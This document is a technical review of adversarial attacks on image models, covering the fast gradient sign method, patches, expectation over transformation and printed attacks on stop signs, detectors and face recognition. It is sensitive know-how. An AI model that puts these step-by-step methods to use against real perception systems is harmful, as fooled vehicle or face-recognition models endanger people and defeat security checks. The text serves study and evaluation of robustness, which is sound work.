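# Expectation over transformation and the design of adversarial perturbations that survive the physical world

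## Adversarial perturbations and the path from file to camera

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, computed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. In computer vision the input is an image, and the change can be too slight for a person to notice. Early research assumed that the attacker could give the altered file directly to the model. But a model behind a camera receives a photograph, and a perturbation computed on a file usually stops working once someone prints it, places it in a scene and photographs it. Since about 2016 researchers have developed methods to make perturbations survive this process. The best known is expectation over transformation (EOT), which optimises a perturbation's average effect over random transformations of the input, such as rotations and changes of brightness. Other methods restrict the colours to printable ones, favour smooth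 patterns, or simulate the camera or the whole three-dimensional scene.

### How a gradient becomes a perturbation

An image classifier assigns a probability to each class. Its cost $J(X, y)$, for an image $X$ and a class $y$, is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to $y$, so a low probability means a high cost. During training, an algorithm computes the gradient of the cost with respect to the model's weights and adjusts the weights to bring the cost down. An attacker leaves the weights alone and computes the gradient with respect to the input, $\nabla_X J$. This gradient holds one number for every colour value in the image: the rate at which the cost rises as that value rises. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced the simplest way of using it, the fast gradient sign method:

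$$X^{adv} = X + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_X J(X, y_{true}))$$

The method changes every colour value by the same amount $\epsilon$, up or down, whichever increases the loss for the true class. The paper attributed the method's success to the nearly linear behaviour of neural networks. In a linear model, the effects of many small changes add up, and a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values to change.

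The norm budget $\epsilon$ limits how far the altered image may lie from the original. Here it bounds the largest change to any single value (the $L_\infty$ norm), so on the usual scale from 0 to 255, a budget of 16 lets each value change by at most 16. A Euclidean ($L_2$) budget bounds the total size of the change and allows a few pixels to change a great deal. Both norms only roughly approximate how visible the change is to people.

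One step along the gradient is crude, because the gradient changes as the image changes. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, took many small steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputed the gradient each time:

$$X^{adv}_{N+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{X,\epsilon}\{X^{adv}_{N} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_X J(X^{adv}_{N}, y_{true}))\}$$

Clipping moves any value outside the budget back to its nearest edge. With $\alpha = 1$ and a budget of 16, the attack ran for 20 steps.

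Both formulas describe untargeted attacks, which succeed if the model gives any wrong answer. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a class and changes the pixels to lower the model's loss for that class. On ImageNet, a benchmark with many closely related classes, an untargeted attack may only make the model mistake one breed of sled dog for another. Kurakin and colleagues therefore also ran a targeted version, using the class the model had rated least likely for each image as the target.

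All of this requires the gradients of the target model, the model whose output the perturbation is meant to change. An attacker who has them is in the white-box setting. An attacker who doesn't can compute the perturbation on another model and rely on transfer, since a perturbation that fools one network often fools another. The term "black-box" covers this attacker as well as one who queries the target model and learns from its outputs.

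A limit on how much each pixel can change makes sense for an image file, but an attacker can't shift a whole physical scene by a few grey levels. A patch confines the perturbation to one region, which the attacker can change freely. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, optimised one such pattern to work in any scene. With their printed sticker on a table, a classifier reported a toaster with 99% confidence. Success rates for patches and whole-image perturbations are not directly comparable, because patches are limited by area and whole-image perturbations by how much they change each pixel.

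### The imaging chain

*Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (Wei, Tang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 150 papers, divides a physical attack into four stages: computing the perturbation, manufacturing it, capturing it with a sensor, and attacking the model. The middle two stages make up the imaging chain, which is everything between the attacker's file and the pixels the model receives.

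Saving the pattern to a file rounds the optimiser's fractional values to whole numbers. The printer can reproduce only a certain set of colours with a given ink and material, called its gamut. It replaces colours outside the gamut with colours inside it, and builds most tints out of tiny dots. The surface adds its own tint, gloss and any curves or creases. Lighting scales the pattern's colours by the light's colour and strength, unevenly where there are shadows or highlights. Viewpoint rotates and foreshortens the pattern, and distance determines how many pixels it covers.

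The camera's lens then blurs fine detail, and its sensor averages the light falling on each of its elements and adds noise. Detail finer than the sensor's grid disappears or turns into false, coarser patterns. The image signal processor, which turns raw sensor readings into a finished picture, fills in missing colour values, corrects the white balance, adjusts contrast, and smooths or sharpens. Compression discards information, mostly in the fine detail that people hardly see. Finally, software resizes the frame to the model's input size, and shrinking a large photograph averages neighbouring pixels again. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Luo and Yuan, 2026), for example, uses images of 640 by 640 pixels for detectors and 448 by 448 for vision-language models.

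### The printed pages of 2016

Kurakin and colleagues asked how much of an ordinary perturbation survives this chain when the attacker does not account for it. They perturbed ImageNet images to fool Inception v3, a standard classifier, and printed clean and perturbed versions in pairs on an office printer at 600 dots per inch. They photographed the sheets by hand with a Nexus 5X phone, in normal indoor light and from roughly straight on. QR codes in the corners of each sheet let a program find the page in the photograph, undo the perspective and crop each picture to a square of its original size. They discarded any photograph in which the program missed a code, typically losing 3% to 6% of the images.

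Their measure was the destruction rate, the share of successful adversarial images that a transformation $T$ turns back into correctly classified ones:

$$d = \frac{\sum_{k} C(X^k, y^k_{true}) \, \overline{C(X^k_{adv}, y^k_{true})} \, C(T(X^k_{adv}), y^k_{true})}{\sum_{k} C(X^k, y^k_{true}) \, \overline{C(X^k_{adv}, y^k_{true})}}$$

$C(X, y)$ is 1 if the model labels $X$ as $y$ and 0 otherwise, and the bar swaps the two values. The denominator counts the images that the model labeled correctly when clean and incorrectly when perturbed. The numerator counts those images that it labeled correctly again after the perturbed versions were printed and photographed.

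For each method and budget, they drew 102 images at random. They also ran a prefiltered case with 102 images for which the attack had already fooled the model from the digital file and the model was at least 80% confident in its predictions. The results for a budget of 16 are below. Accuracies are for the random images and count only the model's top prediction.

| Method | Accuracy, perturbed files | Accuracy, perturbed photos | Accuracy, clean photos | Destruction rate, random images | Destruction rate, prefiltered |
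|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% | 12.5% | 5.1% |
| Iterative | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% | 40.4% | 60.0% |
| Iterative, least likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% | 72.2% | 87.5% |

The attacks' order of strength reverses when the images are printed and photographed. The least-likely-class attack left the model with almost no correct answers on the files but lost most of its effect in the photographs, while the one-step attack lost very little. Kurakin and colleagues reasoned that iterative methods find subtler patterns, which depend on exact pixel values that printing disturbs. The prefiltered column fits that explanation, since the iterative attacks survived less well on images chosen because the model had been most confident in its wrong answers. All three attacks did badly at smaller budgets. At a budget of 2, their destruction rates on random images were 61.1%,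 71.7% and 82.1%.

To find out which parts of the chain destroyed the adversarial examples, they applied artificial transformations to 1,000 images. Changes in brightness and contrast destroyed under 5% of the one-step and basic iterative examples, and under 20% of the least-likely-class ones. Blur, noise and JPEG compression destroyed far more, up to 80% or 90% of the iterative examples.

The destruction rate counts only perturbed images that return to the true label, so it does not show whether a targeted image was still classified as the chosen class after printing. It also does not account for the model's errors on photographs of clean prints. In the prefiltered least-likely-class test, the model misclassified 12.5% of the perturbed photographs and 4.2% of the clean ones. The experiment barely tested changes in viewpoint or distance, because the cropping restored the size and shape of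 every picture.

### The 2017 argument from distance and angle

In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued that a moving car is hard to fool because its camera captures a stop sign from many distances and angles as it approaches. If a perturbation works only in a narrow range of them, the detector will still recognize the sign in most frames, and a simple majority vote over recent frames will give the right answer.

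Researchers attacked YOLO, a detector that draws labelled boxes around objects, with one-step, iterative and optimisation-based perturbations of 100 cropped stop-sign photographs. They printed the results on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 m and 1.5 m, distances chosen to mimic a full-size sign a few metres away. At 0.5 m, YOLO found 65% of the clean signs and 29% of the iteratively perturbed ones. At 1.5 m, it found 28% and 27%. Between the two distances, the destruction rate rose from 32% to 86% for the iterative attack and from 51% to 93% for the optimisation-based attack.

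They then fixed a few larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen, recording two frames a second. YOLO rarely mislabelled the perturbed signs; in one run it detected a sports ball for two frames.

The evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. At 1.5 m, YOLO missed 72% of the clean prints, which left little room for any attack to show an effect, and the published percentages appear to be calculated from only the 28 clean signs it detected. Only one small laboratory test examined viewing angle, and in it a perturbed sign seen from about 20 cm was identified as a toilet from one direction only. The paper acknowledges that its attack wasted effort on parts of the detector's output unrelated to stop signs. Greater distance also does not always weaken an attack. One-step perturbations computed on a separate sign classifier had coarser patterns,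 and YOLO missed more of those signs at 1.5 m than at 0.5 m, relative to clean ones.

Every perturbation in the study came from a method that optimises for a single fixed image, so the experiments support a claim only about such methods. They leave open whether a better method could produce perturbations that work across a range of views, a question Lu and colleagues raised themselves. A second paper, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), included the qualifier "currently" in its title. By December, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017) had reported patterns that fooled detectors. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues gave the general answer in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2018) with EOT, which includes the changing views in the optimisation.

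### Measuring success

Most later studies report an attack success rate, the share of eligible test images on which the attack achieves its goal, but they define "eligible" differently. Wei and colleagues count the objects that the model recognised before the attack. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, do much the same for vehicles seen from the air, and require the area shared by the model's clean prediction and the true outline to be at least half of their combined area.

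The measured success rate of a patch also depends on the mix of views photographed. In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) photographed printed patches on seven objects and found an overall success rate of 45.26%. Within a metre of the object, the rate was 62.57% for views less than 15 degrees off centre and 0.19% for views beyond 45 degrees.

For targeted attacks Athalye and colleagues use adversariality, the share of views that the model assigns to the chosen class. With transformations $t$ drawn from a distribution $T$, a perturbed input $x'$ and a chosen class $y_{adv}$, it is

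$$\mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}[C(t(x'), y_{adv})]$$

Adversariality is a stricter measure than the error rate because it counts only the wrong answer the attacker chose. In 100 photographs of a 3D-printed baseball, the classifier gave the chosen answer, espresso, 59 times and some other wrong answer 31 times, so adversariality was 59% and the error rate was 90%.

Detection studies often report average precision. Precision is the share of a detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds. Lowering the confidence threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision, and average precision is the area under the resulting precision-recall curve. In one setting, *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) reports a mean average precision of 34.15% on clean images and between 6.38% and 13.50% with optimised patches.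 This drop reflects false boxes as well as missed objects, so it cannot be read as the share of objects hidden.

A patch also covers part of the object, which alone can make a detector miss it. A size-matched control, an unoptimised object of the same size in the same position, separates this effect from the pattern's. Suppose a detector finds 100 people in clean photographs. It misses 70 of them when they wear an optimised patch and 40 when they wear a plain grey square, and all 40 are among the 70. The raw success rate is 70%, but subtracting the control leaves 30 percentage points for the pattern. Liang and colleagues argue that subtraction understates the pattern's effect when the grey square causes so many misses on its own. They count only the people whom the detector still finds behind the square, which here gives 30 misses out of 60, or 50%. This method leaves a smaller sample, and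 one of their models passed the grey-square test on only 305 of 999 street images.

Shrestha and colleagues tested vehicle roof decals in simulated aerial images. An optimised decal defeated the detector FCOS on 5.3% of eligible vehicles, and an unoptimised decal of the same size defeated it on 4.9%, so nearly all of the apparent effect came from the presence of a decal. Against DeepLabv3, a model that labels every pixel, the same two decals had success rates of 76.8% and 17.3%, so most of the effect came from the optimised pattern.

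A patch's measured effect also depends on the control. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) used a blank black screen and a patch of random noise as controls. Yuan and Zhang subtracted the model's failures on unpatched views, which corrects for failures caused by awkward angles but not for those caused by the patch covering part of the view.

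## Expectation over transformation: the objective and the algorithm

EOT optimises for a distribution of random transformations, whereas the attacks of 2016 and 2017 optimised for one fixed image. The attacker chooses this distribution to represent changes in viewpoint, lighting and camera. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) describes EOT as the standard pipeline for physical-world attacks.

### The objective

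With $y_{adv}$ as the chosen class, a standard targeted attack on an image $x$ solves for the perturbed image $x'$:

$$\max_{x'} \; \log P(y_{adv} \mid x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x' - x \rVert_p \le \epsilon$$

This assumes that the model receives $x'$ itself. A model behind a camera receives $t(x')$, where $t$ is whatever the imaging chain did to the image on that occasion. Athalye and colleagues treat $t$ as a random draw from a transformation distribution $T$ and maximise

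$$\mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\log P(y_{adv} \mid t(x'))\big] \; - \; \lambda \, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\lVert \mathrm{LAB}(t(x')) - \mathrm{LAB}(t(x)) \rVert_2\big]$$

$\mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}$ is the average over draws of $t$ from $T$. The first term is the average log-probability of the chosen class. The second penalizes visible change, measured in CIELAB, a colour space in which distance roughly matches perceived difference. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms, and raising it makes the perturbation fainter but fools the model less reliably.

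The logarithm penalises complete failures heavily. Suppose one perturbation gives the chosen class a probability of 0.9 in nine views and 0.0001 in a tenth, while another gives it 0.5 in all ten. The first has the higher average probability, but its average log-probability is −1.02 against −0.69 for the second, so the second scores better on the objective.

The penalty compares the two images after the transformation because viewers see only the transformed versions. This matters most when $x$ is not a picture. For the 3D-printed turtle that Athalye and colleagues made, $x$ was the texture wrapped around the model, and $t$ rendered the object from a random viewpoint. A limit on the texture file would penalize a change on a hidden or foreshortened patch as much as one in full view. Both images must also undergo the same $t$, because comparing $t(x')$ with the untransformed $x$ would count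 a rotation, for example, as part of the perturbation.

A penalty is also easier to handle here than a hard limit, because the optimiser can always follow the penalty's gradient. Clipping can keep the pixels of a file within a limit, but there is no equally simple way to bring a texture back within a limit on how different its renderings look. A hard limit on the file works for flat images, and Athalye and colleagues used one in their 2017 draft.

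### Why the gradient moves inside the average

To improve $x'$, the attacker needs the gradient of an average over infinitely many transformations, which no computer can calculate exactly. EOT relies on the identity

$$\nabla_{x'} \, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\log P(y_{adv} \mid t(x'))\big] = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\nabla_{x'} \log P(y_{adv} \mid t(x'))\big]$$

so the gradient of the average equals the average of the gradients, and a handful of random draws can estimate it. For a finite list of transformations this is the ordinary rule that the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives. For a continuous range it needs conditions, which Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015), in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*, set out. The source of randomness must not depend on the quantity being adjusted, and for every draw the function must be continuous in that quantity.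 EOT meets the first condition because the attacker fixes $T$ in advance. It meets the second if the model and the transformations have no sudden jumps. When the exchange is valid, as *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) explains, the sampled gradient is unbiased: any one estimate may be off, but the errors average out to zero.

When the score is a step function, the gradient of the expected score can differ from the average of the individual gradients. Suppose a pixel has value $x$ between 0 and 1, a random brightness drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 is added to it, and the score is 1 if the sum exceeds 1 and 0 otherwise. The expected score is $x$, so its gradient is 1. But for almost every draw, a tiny change in $x$ doesn't change the score, so the gradient is 0 and the average of the gradients is also 0. Adversariality, the share of views that the model assigns to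 the chosen class, is an average of such step functions. EOT therefore maximises the log-probability, which changes smoothly, even though attackers care about adversariality.

### The loop

Each iteration has six steps.

1. **Draw.** The algorithm draws $n$ transformations $t_1, \dots, t_n$ from $T$.
2. **Transform.** It applies each of them to the current $x'$, and to $x$ for the penalty.
3. **Differentiate.** It runs the target model on each transformed copy and computes the gradient of the objective, back through the model and then through the transformation, to the pixels of $x'$. For a rotated copy, this last stage turns the gradient back to the original orientation, so that it lines up with the attacker's file.
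4. **Average.** It averages the $n$ gradients.
5. **Update.** It moves $x'$ a small step in the direction of the average.
6. **Clip.** It clips $x'$ to the valid range of colour values, and to the budget $\epsilon$ if the attack has one.

With $d$ for the colour distance and $\alpha$ for the step size, one pass is

$$x' \leftarrow \mathrm{Clip}_{[0,1]}\Big\{ x' + \frac{\alpha}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_{x'} \big[ \log P(y_{adv} \mid t_i(x')) - \lambda \, d(t_i(x'), t_i(x)) \big] \Big\}$$

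The next pass draws new transformations. The third step requires transformations with usable derivatives. Rotation, scaling and shifting have them because each new pixel is a weighted average of old ones. The number of draws per step is often small, such as the eight that Yuan and Zhang use.

In *A Step-by-Step Guide to Synthesizing Adversarial Examples*, Athalye applied the loop to a photograph of a cat, with guacamole as the target class. An ordinary perturbation worked on the upright image but failed when he rotated it by 22.5 degrees. He then averaged over ten random rotations per step, each up to 45 degrees in either direction, and the classifier gave the new image a high probability of being guacamole across that range. But he also raised the perturbation budget from 2 to 8 grey levels out of 255, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of EOT. A demonstration notebook for ART,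 a library of attacks and defences, makes a fairer comparison because both methods have a budget of 8 levels and 30 iterations. The ordinary perturbation of a tractor picture failed at 22.5 degrees, and the classifier again recognised the tractor with high confidence. The EOT version was still classified as guacamole at all five angles tested. Each demonstration used only one image.

### A four-pixel example

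A linear score shows what the averaging does to a pattern. Suppose an image has four pixels in a row, and a model computes a score by multiplying their values by the weights (3, −1, 3, −1) and adding the results. The attacker wants to raise the score and may change each pixel by at most $e$. The image reaches the model unchanged half the time and shifted by one pixel the other half, with the last pixel wrapping round to the front.

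An ordinary attack ignores the shift and changes each pixel according to the sign of its weight, by $(+e, -e, +e, -e)$. This raises the score of an unshifted image by $3e + e + 3e + e = 8e$. On a shifted image the changes become $(-e, +e, -e, +e)$, each opposite in sign to its weight, so the score falls by $8e$ and the average gain is zero.

EOT averages the gradients. Shifting the image has the same effect on the score as shifting the weights the other way, so the gradient for a shifted image is (−1, 3, −1, 3), and averaging it with the unshifted gradient gives (1, 1, 1, 1). The best perturbation now raises every pixel by $e$ instead of using the alternating pattern, which depended on exact alignment. It gains $3e - e + 3e - e = 4e$ on an unshifted image and, because a uniform pattern looks the same after a shift, $4e$ on a shifted one. This is half the best-case gain, but it survives the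 shift.

The order of averaging and taking the sign also matters. If the attacker applied the fast gradient sign method to one draw at a time, an unshifted draw would push the pixels by (+, −, +, −), a shifted draw would push them by (−, +, −, +), and the two updates would cancel. Averaging the gradients before taking the sign gives four positive signs instead.

Averaging a gradient with shifted copies of itself amounts to blurring it. *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) uses this to compute one gradient and blur it with a fixed kernel, instead of computing a separate gradient for each shifted image. This shortcut is exact for a linear score, because the gradient is the same for every image, but only approximate for a neural network. The attack was designed for transfer between models, not survival in the physical world, and its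 best version fooled eight defended models 82% of the time on average.

### The test on 1,000 images

Athalye and colleagues applied EOT to 1,000 ImageNet images, with a random target class for each. Every transformation combined rescaling, rotation, a brightness change, added noise and translation. They tested each adversarial image on 1,000 new transformations drawn from the same distribution. Mean adversariality was 96.4%.

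The test transformations were new samples from the distribution used for optimisation, and the whole experiment ran in software. The result shows that a perturbation fitted to sampled transformations also works on unseen ones of the same kind, but it does not measure how well the chosen ranges describe a real printer and camera. The 2017 draft also reports that the attack still worked when printed images were photographed with a phone from several distances and angles, but it gives no counts.

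Later studies have used a similar approach. The table compares the 2018 ranges with those in *The Outline of Deception* (2025), which attacks traffic signs with patches along their edges, and those that Yuan and Zhang used. Colour values run from 0 to 1, so the 2018 brightness change is at most about 13 grey levels out of 255.

| Transformation | Athalye and colleagues, 2D | *The Outline of Deception* | Yuan and Zhang |
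|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | −22.5° to 22.5° | −15° to 15° | −20° to 20° |
| Scale | 0.9 to 1.4 | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.7 to 1.25 |
| Brightness | add −0.05 to 0.05 | multiply by 0.8 to 1.2 | multiply by 0.75 to 1.25 |
| Contrast | – | multiply by 0.9 to 1.1 | multiply by 0.75 to 1.25 |
| Translation | anywhere within the frame | – | up to 12 pixels |
| Other | Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0 to 0.1 | – | colour, gamma, cropping |

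### Data augmentation

Engineers often train image models on randomly rotated, cropped and recoloured copies of their training pictures, a practice called data augmentation. It uses the same kinds of transformations as EOT but adjusts a different thing. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, write standard training as a search for the weights $\theta$ that minimise the average loss over labelled examples. Augmentation adds an average over transformations:

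$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\ell(t(x), y; \theta)\big]$$

Training adjusts a model's weights so that it classifies many transformed images correctly, while EOT leaves the weights fixed and changes one image so that the model misclassifies it under many transformations. The ART library inserts random rotations in front of a trained classifier while the attack runs, updates only the image, and then tests the result on the same classifier without the rotations.

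*The Outline of Deception* still uses EOT, though it looks like an intermediate case because its attack trains a neural network on randomly transformed images. That network is a generator that produces the patches, and the random transformations help it learn to make robust ones. The attacker adjusts the generator's weights.

### Universal perturbations

A universal perturbation is a single pattern that fools a model when added to almost any image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, defined it as a vector $v$, no larger than a chosen size $\xi$, for which

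$$\mathbb{P}_{x \sim \mu}\big(\hat{k}(x + v) \neq \hat{k}(x)\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

Here $\mu$ is a distribution of natural images, $\hat{k}(x)$ is the model's label for $x$, and $1 - \delta$ is the share of images whose labels the attacker wants to change. With a limit of 10 grey levels per pixel value, the perturbations changed the labels of 77.8% to 93.7% of 50,000 validation images, depending on the network.

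Universal perturbations are optimized over random images, whereas EOT optimizes over random transformations. Athalye and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that universal perturbations are no more robust to transformation than ordinary ones. Xu and Singh (2022), in *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, found that standard universal perturbations fail unless they are combined with the image precisely. They proposed averaging over both images and transformations, which they note is computationally harder than averaging over either alone, and reported up to 23% more robustness than the baselines. Their method transforms the perturbation $u$ before adding it to the image, giving $x + t(u)$, as when weather changes the contrast of a transparent sticker on a lens. EOT usually transforms the object and the perturbation together, giving $t(x')$. Xu and Singh tested only digital images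 because they could not print high-resolution transparent stickers.

A patch that has to work in any scene needs both averages. Brown and colleagues optimised theirs over random images $x$, transformations $t$ and locations $l$ at once:

$$\max_{p} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim X, \, t \sim T, \, l \sim L}\big[\log P(y_{adv} \mid A(p, x, l, t))\big]$$

The operator $A$ transforms the patch $p$ and pastes it into the image at location $l$. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026) uses a version of this operator to attack models that control robots from camera images. Each draw places the patch at one random location in a batch of four images, and each update averages the gradients from eight draws.

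Patch attacks often combine EOT with training across many images, so the terms "EOT" and "universal" have blurred. *Dynamic Deception* (2026), for example, credits EOT with ensuring a patch's "universality". The procedure it describes varies both the transformations and the training images during optimisation, and it is the varying images that make a patch universal in the sense of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues.

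### Fixed sets of photographs

An attacker can also let reality supply the variation, by photographing the object many times and optimising over the photographs. In 2016 Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, in *Accessorize to a Crime*, did this for printed spectacle frames that fool face recognition. They took 30 to 50 photographs of each wearer without the frames and looked for one pattern $r$ that minimised the total loss over this set $X$:

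$$\min_{r} \; \sum_{x \in X} J(x + r, \, y_{adv})$$

The photographs captured slight changes of pose. At each iteration the attack also moved the frames by up to three pixels and rotated them by up to four degrees, to allow for the way glasses shift on a face. It therefore already included a small amount of random transformation. All three wearers avoided recognition in at least 80% of their test photographs, though one needed larger frames to fool one of the two models. Success rates for impersonating a specific person ranged from 16% to 100%. The test conditions closely matched those of the original photographs, with a room without outside windows, a fixed distance and a neutral expression.

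Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, used a mixture of real and simulated variation for road signs. They photographed signs at different distances, at different angles and in different light, and added synthetic crops, brightness changes and spatial transformations. Leaving out a term for printable colours, they minimised

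$$\lambda \lVert M \cdot \delta \rVert_p + \mathbb{E}_{x_i \sim X^V}\big[J(x_i + T_i(M \cdot \delta), \, y_{adv})\big]$$

where $X^V$ is the mixed collection of images and the mask $M$ confines the perturbation $\delta$ to chosen parts of the sign. The function $T_i$ aligns the perturbation with the sign in each picture: if the sign appears rotated, the perturbation rotates with it.

The researchers photographed the altered signs from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees off centre. A photograph counted only if the classifier recognised the clean sign from the same position. With a printed poster over a stop sign, their classifier reported a 45 mph speed limit in all 15 positions. Black and white stickers in an abstract pattern also succeeded in all 15, and stickers resembling graffiti succeeded in 10. In video from a car approaching at up to 20 mph, the abstract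 stickers fooled the classifier in 84.8% of the sampled frames. The samples were small, the researchers had built the classifiers themselves, and the tests had no size-matched control.

The two groups worked at the same time and disagreed about where the variation should come from. Eykholt and colleagues argued that synthetic transformations can miss subtle physical effects that real photographs capture. Athalye and colleagues objected that taking and preparing many photographs for each attack is laborious, and that the approach does not clearly extend to three-dimensional objects, where there is no simple mapping between the texture the attacker controls and the photograph.

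Optimising over a finite set of views can also lead to overfitting. In their 2017 draft, Athalye and colleagues tried to make a classifier label a picture of a cat as an oil filter at every zoom level from 1 to 5. An ordinary attack worked only at level 1. An attack optimised for levels 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 worked at those levels but failed between them. EOT, which drew random levels from the whole range, worked throughout. This test used one image and one kind of transformation, so it does not show how large the gap between the methods would be for a varied set of photographs. It does explain why the loop draws new transformations at every step. Eykholt and colleagues' synthetic changes also reduce the risk of overfitting.

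### Where the method fails

Athalye and colleagues name two ways EOT can fail to find an adversarial example. One is that the perturbation budget is too small. In the four-pixel example, suppose the model changes its answer once the score rises by 1, and each pixel may change by up to 0.2. The ordinary attack adds 1.6 to the score on an unshifted image, which is enough, but the EOT attack adds only 0.8.

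The distribution can also be too broad. Their extreme case is a transformation that replaces every pixel with a random value, which leaves no trace of the attacker's changes. Much milder transformations can have the same effect on a particular model. If the four weights were (1, −1, 1, −1), a shift by one pixel would reverse the effect of every perturbation, so the averaged weights would all be zero and no pattern would raise the average score.

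Even when EOT succeeds, it gives no guarantee for views outside the chosen distribution. Eykholt and colleagues cropped their test photographs by hand to match the clean images they had used in the optimisation. When they used looser, partly random crops, the success rate of the abstract stickers fell from 100% to 70% on one classifier and from 80% to 60% on the other. Yuan and Zhang's rotations, shifts and changes of scale do not foreshorten a patch, which may partly explain why their printed patches almost never worked from more than 45 degrees off centre. An attacker can model the imaging chain more precisely or widen the distribution, but a wider distribution generally requires a larger perturbation.

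## Average case, worst case and the choice of distribution

A high average can hide conditions in which a perturbation regularly fails. In *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) optimised perturbations for the average over six versions of each picture in CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs. The versions were the original, two mirror images, a crop, one with altered brightness and one with altered gamma. On one classifier, the attack succeeded on 85% of the perturbed versions, but it succeeded on all six versions for only 56% of the pictures. Which figure matters depends on whether the attacker needs a high average success rate or success under every condition.

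### Four goals

Write $P_t$ for the probability that the model gives the chosen class under transformation $t$. An attacker could pursue any of these goals:

- High mean success, or adversariality.
- High mean log-probability, $\mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}[\log P_t]$, which EOT maximises.
- Success in the worst case, which means making $\min_{t} P_t$ as large as possible.
- Success in at least a set share of views, such as 95%. In its quantile form, this goal maximises the probability $q$ that the pattern reaches in at least that share.

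Suppose pattern A gives the chosen class a probability of 0.99 in 95% of views and 0.001 in the other 5%, while pattern B gives it 0.80 in every view.

| Measure | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probability | 0.94 | 0.80 | A |
| Mean log-probability | −0.35 | −0.22 | B |
| Mean success | 95% | 100% | B |
| Probability in the worst view | 0.001 | 0.80 | B |
| Probability reached in at least 95% of views | 0.99 | 0.80 | A |
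| Probability reached in at least 99% of views | 0.001 | 0.80 | B |

The table includes mean probability because some papers use it to define EOT. *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None* (2020) does so in studying the trade-off between attack success and the range of transformations. A has the higher mean probability but succeeds in fewer views, so mean probability is not the same as mean success.

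The gradients show why the logarithm changes the ranking. Let $m$ be the log-odds of the chosen class, so that $P = 1/(1+e^{-m})$. Then

$$\frac{dP}{dm} = P(1-P), \qquad \frac{d \log P}{dm} = 1-P$$

In a view where A fails, the first expression is about 0.001 and the second about 0.999. In a view where A succeeds, both are about 0.01. An optimiser that maximises mean probability therefore gives a failing view a tenth of the weight of a successful one, while an optimiser that maximises mean log-probability gives it a hundred times the weight. Because EOT in its usual form uses the logarithm, it already goes part of the way towards optimising for the worst case.

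Averaging the log-probability goes only part of the way toward a worst-case goal. If A failed in fewer than about 3% of views, its mean log-probability would be higher than B's, but B would still be better under a worst-case goal, however rare A's failures were. Mean log-probability can also rank a pattern that never works above one that usually does. A pattern that gives the chosen class 0.40 and the true class 0.60 in every view never succeeds, yet its mean log-probability is −0.92. A pattern that gives the chosen class 0.99 in 80% of views and 0.001 in the rest succeeds in that 80% but scores lower, at −1.39.

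Success on a set share of transformations is often closer to what an attacker needs. To beat the majority vote over video frames that Lu and colleagues proposed, for instance, a perturbation has to succeed in more than half of the recent frames. Athalye and colleagues used a set share to choose between solutions. For each of 200 pairs of a 3D model and a target class, they tried four values of $\lambda$, the weight on visible change, and looked for a texture with over 90% adversariality on 100 held-out transformations. The finished textures averaged 83.4% in simulation, with a long tail of weak ones, so some evidently missed the 90% target.

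### Maxima over transformation

Miao, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Isometric 3D Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, replaced EOT's random draws with a search for the most harmful transformations, a method they call maxima over transformation (MaxOT). They attacked classifiers that take a point cloud, a set of points sampled from an object's surface, instead of a photograph. The attacker moves the corners of the object's mesh $M$ to produce an altered mesh $M'$:

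$$\min_{M'} \; \max_{T^* \subset T} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \in T^*}\big[-\log P(y_{adv} \mid t(S(M')))\big] + \beta R(M', M)$$

$S$ samples the points, and $R$ penalises unnatural changes of shape. The inner maximum is over a small set of transformations $T^*$ because the loss has many separate peaks, and an object made robust at one may still fail at another.

The inner search finds the members of $T^*$ one at a time:

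1. It fits a statistical model, called a Gaussian process, to the losses measured so far. The model predicts the loss for untried transformations and how uncertain each prediction is.
2. It picks a starting transformation that the model expects to improve most on the highest loss found so far.
3. It follows the gradient of the loss uphill, adjusting parameters such as the angles of a rotation, and keeps the result.
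4. It adds the new measurements to the statistical model and repeats until the set is full.

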